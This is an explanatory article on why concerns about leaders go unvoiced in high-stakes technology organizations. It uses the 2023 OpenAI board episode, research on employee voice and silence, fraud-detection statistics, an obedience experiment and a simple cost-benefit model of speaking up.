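# Why serious concerns about leadership go unvoiced in high-stakes technology organizations

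## What voice, silence and delay mean

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, thought about removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, for at least a year before the board voted Altman out in November 2023. He confirmed this in court in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He had discussed the removal with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time".

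A leadership concern is a doubt about the honesty, judgement or safety practice of the people who run an organization. Organizational behaviour, the academic field that studies how people act at work, examines why such doubts take so long to reach anyone who could act on them. The question matters most where mistakes kill people or are hard to undo, as in spaceflight programmes, at aircraft makers and, in recent years, at the companies that build advanced AI. Such delays are an old problem. *Applying a Lens of Temporality to Better Understand Voice About Unethical Behaviour* (Brooks, Richmond and Blenkinsopp, 2023) describes how large scandals typically grow. The misconduct starts small, and many people have misgivings but keep them to themselves. A few do speak up, but managers ignore them while the problem is still manageable.

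### Voice and silence

Voice means telling someone who could act about a problem, doubt or idea, when one is not obliged to. Silence means withholding a concern one actually has. Both definitions draw on the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, whose two reviews cover most of the field. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes voice as informal, discretionary upward communication that aims at improvement and challenges the way things are done. An inspector who files a compulsory report is therefore not using voice, but an engineer who stops a vice-president in the corridor to question a launch date is. A person with no concern to raise is not silent in Morrison's sense. This distinction matters when investigators reconstruct an accident, because the minutes of a quiet meeting will look the same whether people saw no problem or saw one and said nothing.

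Someone can speak up every week about schedules and software bugs and still withhold a doubt about the chief executive, so silence is not simply the lack of voice.

In Morrison's account, people decide whether to speak up by judging how likely it is to change anything (perceived impact) and whether it will harm them. A group has psychological safety when its members share the belief that nobody will punish or humiliate them for speaking up. Concerns about leadership are almost by definition about problems, and Morrison notes that psychological safety is more closely linked to voice about problems than to voice about suggestions.

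The second review, Morrison's (2023) *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, deliberately uses a narrow definition. It covers 158 papers from leading journals and excludes both talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outside bodies. These exclusions make sense for studying everyday suggestions, but they omit the early and late stages of raising a concern about leadership. People often try a doubt out on a colleague before they take it higher, and the only people with more power than a chief executive and a board are outside the company. The early stage is also a gap in related research. *Peers* (2023), a systematic review of whistleblowing inside organizations, notes that earlier reviews had rarely looked at the part co-workers play in the decision.

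Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to a body able to act, inside or outside the organization. It overlaps with voice, since an employee who tells a line manager about misconduct is doing both. Brooks and colleagues describe a continuum that runs from raising a concern through speaking up to blowing the whistle. They cite research in which almost all the people who went to an outside body had first raised the matter internally. People usually move along the continuum through escalation, which means taking a concern to someone with more power than the last person they told.

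A more serious problem with borrowing from this literature is that the standard questionnaires do not ask about fraud, harassment or other wrongdoing. Morrison calls ethical voice, meaning speaking up about misconduct, the field's most significant blind spot. Researchers have also tended to assume that whatever helps colleagues helps the organization as its managers see it. That assumption fails for concerns about leadership, because the speaker may be acting for the organization and against the person who runs it. Most findings on voice therefore come from people deciding whether to suggest a better process. The direction of the effects probably holds for doubts about a leader, but there is little reason to trust their size.

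Delay is the time between a person's first serious doubt and the moment it reaches someone able to act on it. One director cannot dismiss a chief executive alone. Sutskever was already on the board when his doubt began, but it reached a group able to act only once enough other directors took it seriously.

### The option of leaving

The word "voice" entered this research from economics. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* dealt mainly with dissatisfied customers and members, and later scholars extended it to employees. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman writes that people who are unhappy with an organization can stay and voice their complaints, hoping to improve matters, or exit and take their business elsewhere. Levine (2013), in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, reads the 1970 book as saying that loyalty causes people to choose voice when both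 options are open.

Costs, however, favor exit over voice. Hirschman at first assumed that exit was generally free of cost, except for the loyal, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later called this good economic reasoning for normal times, but said the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him of its limits.

An AI researcher with an offer from a rival laboratory is close to the normal case. Leaving is safer for the researcher than complaining about the chief executive. A researcher who leaves without raising concerns takes the evidence along, and the directors learn only that someone has changed jobs. Someone who leaves can also still have a financial stake in the company's success. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and in 2026 he put the value of his remaining stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters.

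Researchers in different fields have focused on different parts of Hirschman's scheme. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020), in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice*, point out that scholars of industrial relations, who study unions and grievance procedures, see exit as the main alternative to voice, whereas scholars of organizational behaviour see silence as the alternative and pay little attention to exit. People with a concern about leadership have all of these options and can combine them, for example by staying silent for two years and then resigning.

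### Five stages from doubt to action

A leadership concern has to pass through up to five stages before it has any effect: noticing, becoming sure enough, telling a peer, telling someone with power, and action. Brooks and colleagues use a simpler model with three points in time: when people become aware of an issue, when they speak about it, and when they see a response. The five stages divide the same period more finely because several different obstacles arise between awareness and speech.

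Noticing a problem often takes time. Brooks and colleagues observe that people's view of the same conduct can change. Some people admit what they had half known, and some reassess old evidence in light of new. Others see the facts as they did before and change their minds only about how everyone else sees them. Any of these changes can turn an irritation into a serious doubt months later.

Becoming sure enough takes time for a different reason. A person who accuses a superior wants to be right. Brooks and colleagues describe two decisions at this stage, whether there really is an issue and whether the person is prepared to raise it. Waiting for better evidence can settle the first decision, but it can also be a respectable excuse for putting off the second.

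Morrison's definition leaves out the stage of telling a peer, and there is some evidence on how often people go through it. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, asked former executive MBA students to describe occasions when they had spoken up to a boss, to another manager and to a co-worker, and got 117 usable replies. Where the order of the conversations was clear, people had already discussed with someone else 46% of the issues they took to their boss, and in 89% of those cases a co-worker heard first. So a peer had already heard roughly two in five of the issues that reached a boss. The share was close to three in five for issues taken to managers outside the speaker's chain of command. In about half of the conversations with co-workers, the speakers wanted to check that their concern had merit or to win support for it. In only 21% did they seem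 to think that the co-worker could fix the problem.

These respondents were mostly men in professional and managerial jobs, and they wrote about issues such as product plans and staffing. Doubts about a chief executive's honesty are different, and could plausibly make people either more eager or more afraid to consult a colleague. The survey also leaves out concerns that nobody voiced.

A second study by the same researchers, of 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions, hints at what happens when concerns reach only peers. Units performed better where employees spoke up to the unit's leader, and worse where they spoke up to co-workers with little power to change anything. The second pattern may arise partly because a badly run unit gives colleagues more to complain about. Still, talking to peers does not replace telling someone with power, though it can feel as if it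 does.

People with power can hear a concern and still not act on it. Brooks and colleagues describe one such case, at the children's heart surgery unit of the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. More than 30 children who had surgery there died between 1981 and 1995. Staff voiced concerns as early as 1986 and raised more than 100 formal concerns over the next nine years. In 1989 a pathologist reported that anomalies and surgical flaws had contributed to the death in 29 of 76 post-mortem examinations. An anaesthetist complained to the chief executive, who called it a clinical matter for the clinicians to sort out. Surgery stopped only in 1995, after a child died in an operation that everyone involved except the two surgeons had opposed.

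Time can be lost at every stage, but time lost at the last stage, after a leader has heard the concern, is not strictly delay. At Bristol, delay in the strict sense ended when the complaint reached the chief executive, and what followed was a failure to respond. In practice the two are hard to separate. An employee turned away by one superior has to find another, with less hope of success, and colleagues who saw it happen have less reason to expect that their own concerns will be heard.

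### Why a doubt about the leader is harder to voice

Most advice on speaking up assumes that the boss is not involved in the problem. People go to the boss because the boss can do something about it. In half of the conversations with bosses that Detert and colleagues collected, the speaker cited the boss's control over resources or decisions as a reason. When the concern is about a leader, the person with that power is also the subject of the complaint. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's independent directors, who were not company employees, and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

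Concerns about a leader's conduct are also harder to prove than technical faults, which an engineer can demonstrate with a cracked part or a failed test. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever's memo was 52 pages long. Each item in such a file tends to have an innocent explanation, since a leader who tells two executives different things may simply have changed his mind in between. The case becomes strong only when someone collects the items, but knowledge of them is usually spread among several people who have not compared notes.

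The leader also has power over the people who would have to speak. Chief executives set or influence pay, promotions and who runs which project, and they often have a say in who joins the board that oversees them. Seniority gives limited protection. Murati, who ran OpenAI's technology, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

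Acting on doubts about a leader can endanger the organization the speaker wants to protect, a risk that people who report a faulty valve rarely face. Sutskever backtracked within days and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, saying he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

### Who can speak in an AI company, and to whom

Researchers and engineers are closest to the evidence on safety practice because they see the test results and know which reviews a team skipped. They usually raise concerns with a manager, who may pass them to an executive, who may pass them to the chief executive. Few of them normally deal with directors. Whether a company has a set path around the chief executive, such as a hotline or direct access to the board, tends to depend on the company's age. Brooks and colleagues contrast bureaucracies, which run on schedules and procedures, with young firms,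 which deal with events as they come up. In principle, a young firm could react to a warning faster, but its managers may care more about survival and growth than about ethics. Brooks and colleagues give the example of Theranos, the failed blood-testing company.

Unlike most staff, executives see how the leader treats people in private and whether the leader's accounts to different colleagues agree. They can also reach directors directly. But they work for the chief executive every day, and their closeness may not help. Morrison's second review reports that a better relationship with one's boss goes with more voice up to a point, after which an even closer relationship goes with less.

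Directors can talk among themselves, question the chief executive and, if they have the votes, dismiss them. But they depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company, and some of them may work there. In November 2023, three of OpenAI's six directors, including Altman, were company executives. The three independent directors were not a majority, so they needed at least one executive's vote to dismiss him.

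## How often people stay silent and for how long

Sutskever's year of doubt is on record only because he testified in a lawsuit. Judging whether a year is long would require knowing when many people first doubted a leader and when they told someone who could act. People rarely write down the day a doubt begins, so researchers instead measure how many employees admit to having kept quiet, how long frauds run before anyone exposes them, and how soon after an incident people report it through a company hotline.

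### How many people have kept quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries about times they had felt unable to speak openly to a superior about something that concerned them. Thirty-four (85%) described at least one issue they had thought important but had not raised. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to those above them, and 23% said they were not. The rest could speak only to certain people or on certain subjects, usually a specific task or project rather than how the organization was run.

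People most often kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. One in five had kept quiet about an ethical or fairness issue.

The 85% is the share of interviewees who had held back a concern at least once. It doesn't measure how many concerns each person held back, so someone who raised fifty problems and kept quiet about one counts the same as someone who never raised any. The sample was also small and came from four part-time MBA classes at one university. The invitation described the study as being about speaking to superiors, so people with a story to tell were probably more likely to sign up. The interviews do show that silence is an ordinary experience among people with decent jobs and prospects.

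Of the 34 who had held back, 26 said colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. The interviewers counted such an answer only when the person gave some evidence, such as remarks colleagues had made in private. So in most of these workplaces, several people already had the information their managers lacked.

*Sounds of Silence*, a 2004 article, cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. That figure is more than twenty years old and reflects supervisors' views of the general climate, not specific instances of silence.

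### What people predict and what they do

Surveys can also ask people what they would do if they saw something wrong, but an experiment at the VU University in Amsterdam, published in 2012, suggests that such answers are very unreliable. Psychologists recruited students for €7 or course credit. After excluding 11 who suspected a trick, they had 149 participants, with an average age of about 21.

A formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said that he and an Italian colleague had recently kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had continued because stopping would have spoiled the data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked each participant to write a message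 persuading the friends they had named to take part, and said he might have more such paid work for them later. He added that a university research committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted to hear from students who knew about it.

The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, then led the way to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some of the committee's forms. The message had to be enthusiastic, include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and not mention the harmful effects. The experimenter then left for seven minutes. To report him, a student had only to tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox, without giving a name.

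The psychologists described this set-up in detail to a separate group of 138 students at the same university, and asked them what they would do and what the average student there would do.

| | Said they would do | Expected of the average student | Participants actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse, but not report | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

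The share who said they would report him was about seven times the share who did. The students' forecast for the average student was more realistic, but still four times the actual share. The psychologists suggest this is because most people believe they are better than average, and because people who only imagine a situation underestimate its influence on those in it. Participants who wrote the message tended to say afterwards that it was expected of them, or that it was simply the task.

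Of the 26 students who refused to write the message, only five also reported the experimenter to the committee. The other 21 refused to help but let the study go ahead, which is close to what Hirschman meant by exit. Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had written his message, so a manager watching them would have seen only cooperation.

Those who reported did not differ detectably in personality test results or gender from those who refused or complied. But with groups of 14 and 21, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

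Some of the 114 students who wrote the message and reported nothing may have seen nothing wrong, so they may not have been withholding a concern. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial. Only 30% followed the commands, and the majority refused at some point. The 77% compliance rate in Amsterdam therefore doesn't predict how many engineers would go along with a dishonest executive. Unlike the students, engineers have salaries and shares to lose, but they also have months to think and colleagues to ask.

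The gap between what people predict they would do and what they actually do is the finding more likely to carry over, because it reflects how people see themselves. If a company asks its staff whether they would report a dishonest chief executive, the answers will mostly reflect their good opinion of themselves. Directors who assume that someone would surely have told them are making a similar prediction about other people.

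### How long misconduct runs before someone exposes it

The largest body of data on duration comes from fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks investigators about cases they have handled in which someone enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud had lasted 12 months before detection. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has been 12 since 2022.

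Duration rises steeply with the rank of the culprit:

| Culprit | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | 23 months | $475,000 |

Frauds by owners and executives lasted almost three times as long as those by ordinary employees. This is the figure most relevant to concerns about leadership, but the difference has several possible causes. Executives can override controls and have less of their work checked, so fewer people may notice the fraud, and those who do have more reason to fear the culprit. The type of fraud also matters. Falsified financial statements lasted a median of 24 months and made up 20% of cases in executive departments, compared with 6% overall. The ACFE data do not separate the time when nobody knew about a fraud from the time when somebody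 knew and kept quiet.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Frauds exposed by tips had run for a median of 12 months, the same as those discovered by accident, compared with seven months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring. An auditor can write a program to look for duplicate invoices, but it is hard to imagine one that catches a chief executive giving two directors different accounts of the same meeting, so people reporting their concerns is almost the only way to detect that kind of behavior.

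The duration of a fraud also differs from how long a colleague with serious doubts stays silent. The ACFE figures count from the start of the fraud, and a colleague's first serious doubt normally comes later, so in a case that surfaced, the colleague's delay was probably shorter than the fraud's duration. Investigators can often date the first false invoice, but a doubt about someone's integrity has no such marker, and the person who holds it may later date it too early because hindsight makes the first odd episode look decisive. Sutskever's "at least a year" falls between the medians for employees and executives, but it measures something else. The ACFE cases also provide little evidence about AI companies in particular. The nearest industry category is technology, with 90 cases, which could include anything from a software firm to a phone maker.

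The delay is much shorter in hotline records. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 customer organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, the typical report arrived eight days after the alleged incident, as in the two previous years. When NAVEX uses each organization's average instead, the figure is 24 days, because a few very late reports pull the average up.

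Reports on accounting and auditing took longer. The typical one came 15 days after the incident at the median organization and at least 151 days after it at the slowest tenth of organizations. Reports on health, safety and the environment were the fastest.

The eight-day and twelve-month figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of cases. Half or more of a typical organization's hotline reports concern workplace conduct, such as incivility or harassment, where the person reporting is often the target and knows at once that something has happened. The ACFE cases are schemes that someone was hiding. NAVEX's records also include only people who did report, so an employee who stayed silent for three years and then left does not affect the average. For concerns about a pattern of behaviour, the incident date can also make the delay look shorter than it was. If an employee has doubted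 an executive for two years but gives the date of the latest episode, the gap could appear as a week.

People who are sure of what they saw and willing to report it may do so within days or weeks. The long delays would then come mostly from the time people take to notice a problem, become sure of it and decide whether to speak at all. The hotline data are consistent with this reading but cannot confirm it.

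### Who exposes corporate fraud, and how much stays hidden

ACFE's cases are mostly thefts from employers. Employees play a smaller part in exposing management's deception of investors, which is closer to a failure of leadership. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each case to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, regulators outside the financial markets in 13%, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, in 7%. Employees exposed a larger share in healthcare, where some whistleblowers are legally entitled to part of the money recovered.

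The method probably undercounts employees. If a worker secretly called a journalist and the article named no source, Dyck and colleagues credited the media. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the vice-president who is the best-known whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when her role became known.

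All of these cases surfaced in the end. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate how many frauds never surface. It uses the downfall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) all had reason to look hard at them. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

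The estimate rests on two assumptions. Fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. If both hold, then

share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

If, for example, 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients had been found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the definition of fraud. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. By this estimate, about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, and two thirds of the frauds were never detected.

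The second assumption is surely too strong, since even determined auditors miss things. If some fraud stayed hidden at Andersen's former clients too, the true detection rate is even lower. The first assumption is more open to doubt, because the method would exaggerate how much fraud goes undetected if Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, once the special scrutiny had faded. "Fraud" here also means alleged fraud, because companies almost always settle such lawsuits before a court can rule on intent.

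People inside a company may know about a fraud that no outsider detects. Milliken and colleagues recount Watkins's testimony that there was "widespread knowledge of the company's shaky finances" within Enron. The Andersen comparison doesn't show how many of the hidden frauds were known to other employees and how many only to the culprits. The one-third figure also applies to conduct that breaks securities law and can lead to a lawsuit against the company. Much of what troubles staff about a leader, such as evasive answers to directors or a safety review cut short, may break no law, and new auditors will not be looking for it.

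## How a person weighs the risk of speaking against the chance of being heard

An employee who knows something troubling about a leader that no auditor will look for must decide whether to tell anyone. Management professors Ethan Burris and James Detert call this decision "voice calculus", according to Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023). It involves judging, as Morrison describes, whether speaking is safe and whether it will change anything.

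People can feel safe raising a concern and still doubt that their organization will act on it. In autumn 2025, 766,285 National Health Service staff in England answered a survey that asked about both. According to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), 60.3% felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only 47.6% were confident that their organization would address the concern. At least one in eight therefore felt safe speaking up but lacked that confidence. The gap was slightly wider for unsafe clinical practice, where 71.1% felt secure about raising a concern and 55.5% were confident that their organization would address it.

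### Voice follows impact, silence follows safety

Researchers had long disagreed about whether voice and silence are opposites. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled the results of 162 papers, in which more than 50,000 people had answered questions about voice but only about 12,500 about silence. The correlation between the two was −0.15 after statistical correction, so they share about 2% of their variation. How often people speak up is therefore a very weak predictor of how much they hold back.

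Sherf and colleagues base their explanation on research on motivation. One psychological system drives people towards rewards, and a separate one makes them avoid threats. Voice comes from the first, because people speak up to improve things, and silence comes from the second. Voice and silence are opposites only on a single issue, where a person either speaks or doesn't.

If that is right, perceived impact should matter more for voice, and psychological safety should matter more for silence. The pooled data fit this well:

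| | Share of predicted variation due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the variation that the predictors together explained, which is only part of the total, so the 85% does not mean that safety determines 85% of decisions to keep quiet.

Most studies of voice use a single questionnaire, which cannot show whether people fall silent because they feel unsafe, or fall silent first and then tell themselves that speaking would have been dangerous. A person in a bad mood may also give gloomy answers to every question, which makes the answers look more closely related than they are. The second study in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* dealt with part of this problem by following people for six months. It found the same pattern, and voice and silence did not predict people's later sense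 of safety or impact. This is better evidence about cause than most of the field has, although the concerns were ordinary workplace ones.

A company that visibly acts on suggestions will probably get more of them, but its staff may still think that criticizing the chief executive is dangerous. For directors, a lively exchange of ideas is therefore weak evidence that nobody is holding back doubts about the chief executive.

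### Fear and unspoken rules

*Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño and Edmondson, 2009) argues that fear can keep people quiet without their weighing the risks of speaking. Someone who is suddenly frightened in a meeting may go quiet immediately, while someone with a week to think can deliberate. Someone who has kept quiet many times may no longer notice doing so. The paper is theoretical and draws on fields from neuroscience to anthropology. It gives reasons to expect these patterns but doesn't measure how common each one is.

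Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind such reactions. They began with interviews at a large corporation, 190 of them according to Business Psychology, and found that people hesitated to make even suggestions that would plainly help the company. A survey then tested whether other people held the same beliefs, and two further studies developed questionnaires to measure them. Five beliefs kept appearing, and all five apply with unusual force to a doubt about a chief executive:

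| Unspoken rule | Why it applies to a chief executive |
|---|---|
| Whoever set up a practice will take criticism of it personally | The chief executive set up or approved most important practices |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | A pattern of evasive answers provides neither |
| Don't go over the boss's head | Only the directors rank higher, so every useful route breaks the rule |
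| Don't embarrass the boss in public | A staff meeting may be the only time an engineer can question the chief executive |
| Speaking up damages careers | The chief executive influences pay and promotion |

People who follow these rules often do not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". They think people learn the rules early in life, from parents, teachers and other authorities, and apply them without much thought even where speaking is safe. An engineer may never email a director because the idea doesn't occur to her, not because she has judged it too dangerous. A chief executive who announces that everyone is free to criticize may therefore change little, because many people never asked themselves whether they were free to.

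The evidence that the rules affect behaviour is weaker than the evidence that people hold them. Detert and Edmondson found that the rules helped explain silence even after accounting for other known causes. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, tested them on 1,032 employees of an investment firm, using supervisors' ratings of how much each person spoke up. Only two of the effects on those ratings were statistically significant. This may mean that earlier results were partly due to asking the same people about both their beliefs and their behaviour. It may also mean that supervisors' ratings are a poor test, since supervisors can observe when people speak up but not what they choose to leave unsaid. The findings of Sherf and colleagues favour the second explanation, because beliefs about danger should mainly affect silence.

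### Fear against futility

In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, the most common reason people gave for keeping quiet was fear of being seen negatively. This fear is milder than the fear of dismissal, but it is harder for a company to remove because no policy can stop colleagues from thinking of someone as a complainer.

*Blowing the Whistle* (2011), which reports the largest survey on the question, concludes that the prospect of action mattered more to potential whistleblowers than fear of consequences. In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that protects American civil servants, asked federal employees what would matter to them in deciding whether to report illegal or wasteful activity, and more than 40,000 replied. Ninety per cent said it would be important that someone would correct the problem, and 62% said the same of protection from reprisal. However,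 80% also considered it important that the people who received the report would keep their identity confidential, and the main reason to want that is fear.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. The employees were describing a report they had not made, and the Amsterdam experiment showed how much such descriptions can differ from what people do. People may also find it easier to admit that they thought a report was pointless than that they were afraid. And American law forbids retaliation against federal employees who disclose wrongdoing, so these employees may have had less to fear than people in private companies.

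Their fears had some basis, though. Among employees whose managers or colleagues had learned that they had made a report, 36% said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal within the past year, while 44% said nothing had happened to them. Of the roughly 400 who reported reprisals or threats, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them and 50% said they had received a poor appraisal. Only 9% said they had lost their job, but that figure is bound to be too low because the survey covered people who were still employed.

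Other research finds a large role for resignation. *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's overview for practitioners, cites a recent synthesis suggesting that apathy may be a more common cause of silence than fear. Morrison's second *Employee Voice and Silence* review describes a study of 33 countries, which found that in cultures that accept large differences in power, more people kept quiet out of resignation or to protect others, but not out of fear. NYU Stern summarizes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison and two colleagues found that people who felt powerless withheld more. Powerlessness could raise the perceived risk of speaking or lower the perceived chance of being heard, since someone with little power is easy to punish and easy to ignore.

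For everyday problems, futility is probably at least as common a reason for silence as fear. Fear is likely to matter more when the concern is about a leader, who has far more power to retaliate than an annoyed supervisor. But the leader also influences whether anything changes. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a public appeal based partly on interviews with current and former staff, describes employees who suspect that reporting a concern would either achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". These impressions come from people who agreed to talk, and they do not show how many employees share them. AIWI, a group that has surveyed staff at six leading AI companies, has promised a report that might show this.

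### A worked example

A simple model shows how the two judgements combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a person speaks up if

p × q × B > C

where p is the chance that the concern is right, q the chance that speaking changes something, B the benefit if it does, and C the personal cost of speaking. B and C must be in the same units, whatever these are, and B includes benefits to other people as far as the speaker cares about them. Dividing both sides by q × B gives the certainty a person needs before speaking:

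p > C ÷ (q × B)

Suppose an engineer suspects that the chief executive has misled the directors about a safety test. Speaking is worthwhile when p × q × B exceeds C, where p is the probability that the suspicion is right, q is the chance that speaking leads to action if it is right, B is the benefit of that action, and C is the expected harm to the engineer from speaking. Let B be 100. If the engineer can reach an independent director who may well take the matter seriously, q might be 0.2 and C might be 8, so the engineer should speak once p passes 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. If the engineer can reach only an executive loyal to the chief executive, q might be 0.05 and C might be 15. The threshold is then 15 ÷ 5 = 3, and since no probability can exceed 1, the engineer stays silent even when certain.

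Changing one number at a time shows which one matters more here:

| Situation | q | C | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | 0.2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Same chance of change, higher cost | 0.2 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Lower chance of change, same cost | 0.05 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Loyal executive | 0.05 | 15 | 3 |

The higher penalty alone makes the engineer more cautious, but the engineer would still raise a sufficiently well-documented concern. The lower chance of change alone keeps the engineer silent however well documented the concern is. In this example, removing every penalty except the original 8 would not get the engineer to speak while the loyal executive remained the only recipient. With other numbers, the penalty alone could also rule out speaking, as any penalty above 20 would if q, the chance of change, were 0.2.

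In the model, the choice of whom to tell is decisive, and some evidence supports this. Burris et al. (2022) found in a field study that how much speaking up improved people's own work performance depended on whether they spoke to a boss or a peer and on how competent that person was. The boss's usual advantage as a listener disappears when the concern is about the chief executive.

An accuser usually suffers more if the accusation turns out to be false. Suppose the engineer loses 8 by speaking if the concern is right and 20 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the concern is right, and speaking brings a gain of 20 when it is, then speaking is worthwhile when 20p > 8p + 20(1 − p), or p > 0.625. The threshold would be 0.4 if the loss were 8 either way. This may be one reason why people who doubt a leader's honesty collect so much material before telling anyone.

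### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting can be sensible even for someone who already has reason to speak. Suppose the engineer is 50% sure and the independent director is available. Speaking now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. In three months the company will finish an internal review, after which the engineer will be either 80% or 20% sure, with equal chances. At 80%, speaking will be worth 16 − 8 = 8. At 20%, the engineer will say nothing and lose nothing. On average, waiting is worth 4, twice as much as speaking now. Economists call the gain from waiting option value.

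The gain from waiting disappears if the problem becomes much harder to fix in the meantime. In this example, speaking now is better if B will fall below 75 within the three months. There is also no gain if the new evidence could not change the decision. If the review would leave the engineer either 55% or 45% sure, both above the 40% threshold, the engineer would speak either way and has no reason to wait. Doubts about honesty tend to grow through small episodes, such as one more account of a meeting that doesn't match another, so people who wait for the next one before speaking often learn little that would change their minds.

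Some advice nevertheless favours patience. SHRM's *Speaking Truth to Power* quotes Detert, who found that people whose courage at work had paid off were "masters of good timing" who held off when the moment looked wrong. The article also advises people to have their evidence ready. But the advice about timing draws on people who eventually spoke. Others may have waited just as patiently until they left the company, and they would not be counted as courageous or as having chosen the wrong moment.

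Waiting also gives a person more to lose by speaking. Whoever hears a year-old concern will ask why it took a year, and may conclude that it can't have been very serious. The engineer has also attended the reviews, signed the documents and perhaps recruited friends to the company, so making the accusation now means admitting to having taken part. If these things add 1 to C each month, the threshold rises from 0.4 at the start to 0.7 after six months and 1 after a year. The engineer's certainty would have to grow by five percentage points a month to keep pace. Most of the students who reported the Amsterdam experimenter had cooperated first, but only for minutes, so they had little to explain.

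The chance that speaking up will change something rises if other people come to share the doubt, and falls as the decisions in question become final. Rosen cites research showing that ideas raised early in a project may be more usable than those raised late. The same is likely true of doubts about a safety review, because they are easiest to act on before the company releases the product.

### Duty, loyalty and anger

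The federal survey gives some support to the idea that people weigh consequences. Ninety-seven per cent said a possible danger to lives, where the benefit of reporting would be very large, would matter to their decision. But 82% also said it would matter that they considered something a serious ethical violation, even if it cost the government little. Many people evidently feel obliged to report some things whatever the benefit. Only 16% said a cash award would be important.

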